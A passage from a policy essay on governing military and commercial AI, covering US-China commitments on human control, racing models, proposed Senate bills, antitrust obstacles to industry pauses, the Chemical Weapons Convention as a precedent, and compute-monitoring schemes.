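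Another series of meetings, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers military uses of AI from logistics to targeting. Its statements are not binding either, and the countries with the most military AI, the United States and China, have stopped endorsing them as the documents have become more specific. Both countries endorsed a general call for responsible use at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document but China did not. Neither country was among the 35 that signed a set of principles in Spain in February 2026, out of 85 present, Reuters reported.

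The two countries have made their own commitments to each other, but only some of them are in writing.

| Meeting | Commitment | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written summaries from both governments |
| Summit of September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | American announcement |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, without details |
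| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI "always under human control" | China's account |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans always involved in military decisions made with AI | US Treasury Secretary's remarks |

The 2024 commitment is the firmest, because Presidents Biden and Xi had their governments publish matching sentences. It is still a political statement, not a treaty, and has no means of checking compliance. It also covers only human control of the decision to launch. A president who orders a launch after an AI system falsely reports incoming missiles has kept that control, so the commitment would not prevent one of the more plausible ways for AI to cause a nuclear war.

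Guidance under a Biden-era memorandum forbade American agencies from removing a human from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 has since rescinded both. Congress had put a similar principle into the defence law for 2025, so the policy probably survives in a less detailed form.

The talks of 2026 were broader and vaguer. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) covers the September announcement, and Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) gives the two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).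 Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but an army cannot train its officers to follow a rule that appears only in another country's press remarks. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to switching on the machine. The incident channel may be more useful, since officials can use it without agreeing on a definition.

### Whether the military should be exempt

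Defenders of the exemptions first argue that countries should control their own militaries, since few voters would want an EU regulator or a Californian official deciding which weapons their army may use. This is a good reason for the EU to leave military AI to its member states, but not for those states to leave it unregulated. Their parliaments could pass the rules that the EU did not.

Secrecy is a more practical concern. Civilian AI law relies on developers publishing reports and suppliers registering high-risk products. If an army published its targeting software's error rate in snow, an enemy could use it to decide when to attack. Auditors could still inspect military AI without making such details public. Legislatures already let auditors with security clearances examine secret programmes, and GAO has counted the staff in the Pentagon's responsible-AI office without endangering anyone.

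Military officials also fear losing ground to rivals who accept no such limits. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every autonomous weapon it uses in Ukraine. CSIS proposes experimenting with the systems in American training exercises and carefully evaluating how they fail. A legal duty to test weapons before combat would therefore interfere little with this proposal. It would interfere more with a commander who wanted an untested system during a war, which is where the case for an exemption is strongest.

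Critics answer that the exemptions leave the most dangerous uses with the weakest outside checks. A hospital's triage error can kill one patient at a time, whereas faulty targeting software can send missiles to many wrong places in a night. The law of war applies to those strikes, but it mainly governs how people fight. It sets no standards for training data or software updates, and investigators usually examine a strike after the victims are dead. Directive 3000.09 partly fills this gap by requiring tests before troops receive a weapon and again when its software changes. But the officials who apply the directive also want weapons quickly, and they can rewrite it without a vote. The civil liberties group EPIC makes a similar complaint in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which says NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional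 rights.

The critics have the better case on testing and incident reports, which cleared inspectors could handle in secret. Their case is weaker on detailed rules for combat, where legislators know little and conditions change quickly. Secrecy also has a drawback for the armed forces themselves. China cannot know whether the Pentagon enforces its own rule on human judgment, so the rule gives Chinese commanders little reason to think they can safely adopt a similar one.

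## Designs for safety constraints that bind firms and militaries alike

Two firms that would both prefer to slow down can find it as hard to trust each other as two armies do, because each expects to fall behind if it takes precautions alone. Mathematical models of this problem help explain why a safety constraint that works in the commercial race can fail once armed forces become customers.

### Why competitors cut safety

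In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability, c, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the teams' enmity.

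Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that trims its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but takes a greater risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and μ, these effects balance at

s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if the result is above 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. Extra rivals reduce safety because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking a risk. Halving the enmity between two teams makes both completely safe.

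When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on how close its rival is. If the leader is ahead by a margin Δ, the runner-up can overtake it only by accepting a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. This stops being worthwhile for the runner-up once the leader's safety has fallen to Δ/e. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can keep its safety level at 0.6, but one that is 0.1 ahead has to cut it to 0.1. Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous overall. For two teams with μ and e at 1, it raises the chance of disaster from a half to two-thirds.

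The model has a single finish line, whereas AI firms release new systems every few months and can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and both firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. Among the outcomes the paper focuses on, only a race is stable when the risk is low, and only "pacing", in which the leader stops to let safety research catch up, is stable when the risk is high. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

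Two evenly matched firms that have just reached the safety threshold both do better by pacing if the yearly risk from racing exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both firms race. With invented values of 0.5 for g and 20 per cent a year for α − β, the firms do better by racing until the risk of disaster exceeds 10 per cent a year. Most people would accept far less risk, but the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

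Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues because the two models describe different uses of information. A leader may cut safety out of fear when it knows a rival is close, but knowing that the rival has kept its promise can make restraint possible.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of victory. States that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public information about capabilities is usually less risky than private information. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) also model such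 races in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, that state holds back a risky technology unless it catches up.

A leader may also be able to persuade a laggard to give up one kind of technology by sharing other discoveries in return, as *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes. Such a pact needs no outside enforcer if each side gains more by keeping to it than by cheating.

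Some researchers dispute the assumption that racing is worthwhile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem. If so, governments could slow down partly out of self-interest. But people may race even when it is unwise. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but added to a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind helped explain unsafe choices, as did participants' taste for risk. A game between strangers is weak evidence about how companies behave, though executives describe similar fears.

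### Whether this is an arms race

The defence analyst Paul Scharre argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is real but does not amount to an arms race. By the definition he uses, rivals in an arms race raise military spending by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a normal 4 to 5 per cent. The US military spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition".

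A treaty that capped military AI budgets would not address Scharre's main worry, which is that armed forces will skip tests to field a system first. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Its developers, under time pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The Osprey had no close foreign competitor, so deadlines alone can lead developers to skip tests.

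### A worked example

A safety constraint that holds under commercial or military competition alone can fail when firms face both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm would gain 6 in the market by being the only one to drop the constraint, but would face a penalty of 10, perhaps in fines and lost trust. It therefore keeps the constraint. Now suppose the armed forces offer a firm without the constraint a contract worth 5, and blacklist firms that keep it, which costs each of them 3. Dropping the constraint is now worth 6 + 5 + 3 = 14, so the firm will drop it unless the penalty exceeds 14.

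This assumes the firm needs one policy for all its customers. If it can make a separate military version at no extra cost, it can drop the constraint only in that version and gain 5 + 3 = 8.

| Firm's choice | Gain | Net result if the penalty of 10 covers every version | Net result if the military version is exempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the constraint everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop it in the military version only | 8 | −2 | 8 |
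| Drop it everywhere | 14 | 4 | 4 |

If the penalty covers every version, the firm drops the constraint everywhere, because it pays the same 10 whether it does so for the military alone or for all customers. If the military version is exempt, the firm drops the constraint only there, and civilian customers stay protected. Raising the penalty to 15 would restore the constraint if every version is covered, but would not restore it in an exempt military version. If a separate version cost more than 4, a firm with an exempt military version would do better to drop the constraint for everyone.

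The government controls two of these numbers. Whenever the penalty rises, it can offer a larger contract or threaten a harsher punishment, and Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work shows that it may be willing to punish. A durable constraint therefore has to limit what the military can ask for as well as what the firm can sell.

### Laws on what the military may do

Because the Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause covers only legal uses, Congress can put a limit into every contract simply by making a use illegal. No vendor then has to lose business by refusing that use.

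Senators proposed several such laws in 2026. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or spy on Americans, and from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation (Senator Slotkin's office, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force*, 2026). The Defense Secretary could personally waive the limit on autonomous weapons in writing (congress.wiki, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*). A bill from Kirsten Gillibrand would also establish a clear chain of human accountability for AI on the battlefield (Defense One, *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, 2026).

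A third bill, from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, has advanced furthest. It would require the Pentagon to make the most of AI, but with a manual override until a system is about as reliable as one with a human crew, according to the *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Coons's office. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the bill into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, with the Republican majority's agreement. As the Arms Control Association reports, the draft would make the Pentagon's existing weapons reviews a legal duty. Autonomous weapons would have to record how they select targets and let operators intervene. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses, and could not let AI make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

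The House bill is less specific than the Senate's and leaves more to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's was still a committee draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Even if the Senate's rules became law, they would depend on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

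The main objection is that an American law would restrain only American forces. An article in Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." This is a stronger argument against slowing research than against these bills. They mostly require control and testing, and a weapon that its operators cannot stop is a poor defense against Chinese weapons. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Pentagon says its guidelines already forbid mass surveillance and autonomous killing. If they do, the bills would place little extra burden on it.

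### The same terms for every vendor

A government could also put the same use limits in all its AI contracts. Vendors would still compete on price and quality, but none could win work by offering looser terms. In the worked example, the firm could then get the contract and stay off the blacklist while keeping its constraint. Its gain from dropping the constraint would fall back to 6, so the penalty of 10 would again be enough to deter it.

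The Pentagon already uses identical terms in its any-lawful-use clause to remove limits. The Coons bill comes closest to using the same method for safety, because it would set rules for acquiring autonomous weapons as well as using them. Any company that wanted to sell such a weapon would have to build in the same kind of override.

A department that can set identical terms for every vendor can also relax them all in a single memorandum, and a company with a better model could no longer bargain for stricter ones. Congress could reduce this danger by fixing the minimum terms in law and making the Pentagon publish them. Competitors could then check that nobody had received a private exception, which they cannot do when the contracts are secret. The limits could still vary by task, since payroll software does not need the same rules as targeting software.

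This design does little about open-weight models, which an army can use without a contract. Limits on their use would have to bind the army directly.

### Agreements among firms

If all the leading firms kept the same safety limit, none would lose customers to another for keeping it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several kinds of cooperation, from sharing accident reports to pausing development together. OpenAI and Anthropic tried one of the milder kinds in 2025 by testing each other's models in a pilot exercise.

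Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett offer the most developed plan for a joint pause. Firms would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other firms, which would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a joint pause by AI firms. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn deals between competitors to limit output, regardless of the reasons. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause might fall under this rule. Firms could reduce the risk by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. But the features that make a pause credible, such as commitments, checks and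 consequences for cheating, are also evidence of an agreement.

Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, who claimed that competing on price would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the potential harm is so large and would fall mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers could still advise against a pause that might lead to years in court and triple damages.

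In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In July senior staff from several rival firms signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). By then OpenAI had paused its own training after a security breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That pause was a response to an emergency, so it does not show that a firm would pause for long while its rivals continued.

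On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later four paying subscribers sued the companies, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Amodei had suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety discussions, but OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies need not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint rests on the companies' public statements. Publicly agreeing that slower progress would be good is weaker than promising to slow down, so the case does not settle whether an actual pact to slow down would be legal.

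The companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the government's hostile response. The government's suspicion is reasonable, because a pause that also bound smaller rivals could protect the leaders' profits. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August the chairman of the commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, had cited almost weekly model releases as a sign of healthy competition. Those releases would worry someone who thinks firms are testing too little.

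Regulators have received conflicting advice. The free-market think tank CEI wants legal protection for cooperation on AI safety, while the American Antitrust Institute opposes such protection in any industry. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already allows more joint safety work than the companies assume. Felstead thinks the cleanest way to bring about a pause is a law that orders firms to stop at specified capability thresholds, because firms would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring. He does not expect Congress to pass one soon.

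Even a legal pact among firms would leave the armed forces free to buy from a company outside it. Suppliers that jointly refused the Pentagon certain uses might also be accused of boycotting a customer. A pact would work better alongside a law on military use.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same ban to companies and armies. Its 193 member states promise never to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Each must also ban the same activities for people and companies under its jurisdiction.

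The convention defines a weapon mainly by its purpose. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them count as weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and keeps types and quantities that fit it. Chlorine is legal for treating drinking water but is a chemical weapon in an artillery shell. The definition also covers poisons invented after it was written. Armed forces may still use chemicals for other jobs, such as fuelling rockets, and keep small amounts of poison to test gas masks.

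Inspectors need something more concrete than intentions, so the convention also lists chemicals in three groups. The first contains agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use. The third includes phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and factories now use in large amounts to make plastics. Companies must declare production above certain quantities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit civilian plants, compare the equipment and records with the declarations, and may take samples. A company can cover up unrelated equipment to protect trade secrets. Any member state can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another, though governments have been reluctant to use this power.

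By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. Syria used chemical weapons even after joining in 2013, but the treaty has let governments monitor a huge civilian industry without closing it. Chemical companies helped design the inspections. Members restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out, which gives those countries a reason to join. Stafford and Trager's proposed pact would likewise reward a state for giving up one technology.

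AI lacks several things that made the ban on chemical weapons possible. Governments could give up chemical weapons as a class because many armed forces had come to see them as hard to control and of limited use. No major power wants to give up military AI, which helps with tasks from supply records to air defence. Governments could agree to ban narrower purposes, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but inspectors would have to show what a system was for. Inspectors can find sarin in a sample from a chemical plant, but a chip that has trained targeting software looks the same to them as one that has trained a shopping assistant. A user can also switch a general-purpose model between tasks by changing its instructions.

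Quantities are also less revealing for AI than for chemical weapons. If a plant holds tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient and has no civilian customers, inspectors have reason to be suspicious, but no amount of compute is useful only for weapons. Inspectors can also watch workers destroy a stock of mustard gas, but they cannot be sure that a developer who deletes a model has not kept a copy.

### Limits on chips and data centres

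Governments could instead monitor the physical inputs that AI needs, similar to what they have done with nuclear technology. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) explains that after 1945 states began to regulate the spread of dangerous technologies in peacetime, as well as their use in war. An early plan for international control of atomic energy failed, but governments later agreed on test bans and rules against proliferation.

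A limit on AI training could be enforced in stages. Chip makers would report where they sent their products, and governments would register data centres above a certain size. Inspectors could check these declarations against sales records, satellite images and electricity use. They would then need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips record traces of a model at intervals during training. The developer would have to explain how it got from one trace to the next, and inspectors could check the explanation by repeating a small part of the training.

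A lower limit on training compute would be harder to enforce. An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A site that large is difficult to hide. A run of 10^24 operations takes only about 290 chips for 100 days, and those could fit in an ordinary commercial building. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute for a given capability, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit and searching for smaller sites. Limits on computer exports became harder to enforce in the 1990s for a similar reason.

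The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted an international agreement in November 2025 that would ban training above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. By contrast, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed according to Fudenberg and Koh, sets no limit now. Fudenberg and Koh also cite proposals from 2025 and 2026 in which the United States and China would enforce a deal by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. The threat might deter cheating, but a false alarm could start the conflict that the deal was meant to prevent.

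Inspection has to reveal enough to build trust without showing each side exactly how close its rival is. A check on total compute may be safer in this respect than a shared test of every new model, since it gives only a rough idea of capability. But it would not restrict many military uses, because the software that steers a drone into a tank runs on a small computer, and an army can use an existing model for planning or targeting without another large training run. Limits on chips could slow the development of frontier models for firms and armies alike, but laws would still have to govern how armies used the models they had.

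The main objection is that governments would have to admit inspectors to places they consider secret. Military data centres would be the hardest to open, and the Pentagon has already asked Congress to fund its own secure ones. If an agreement exempted military sites, a government could move a forbidden training run into one and let a private developer's engineers carry it out.
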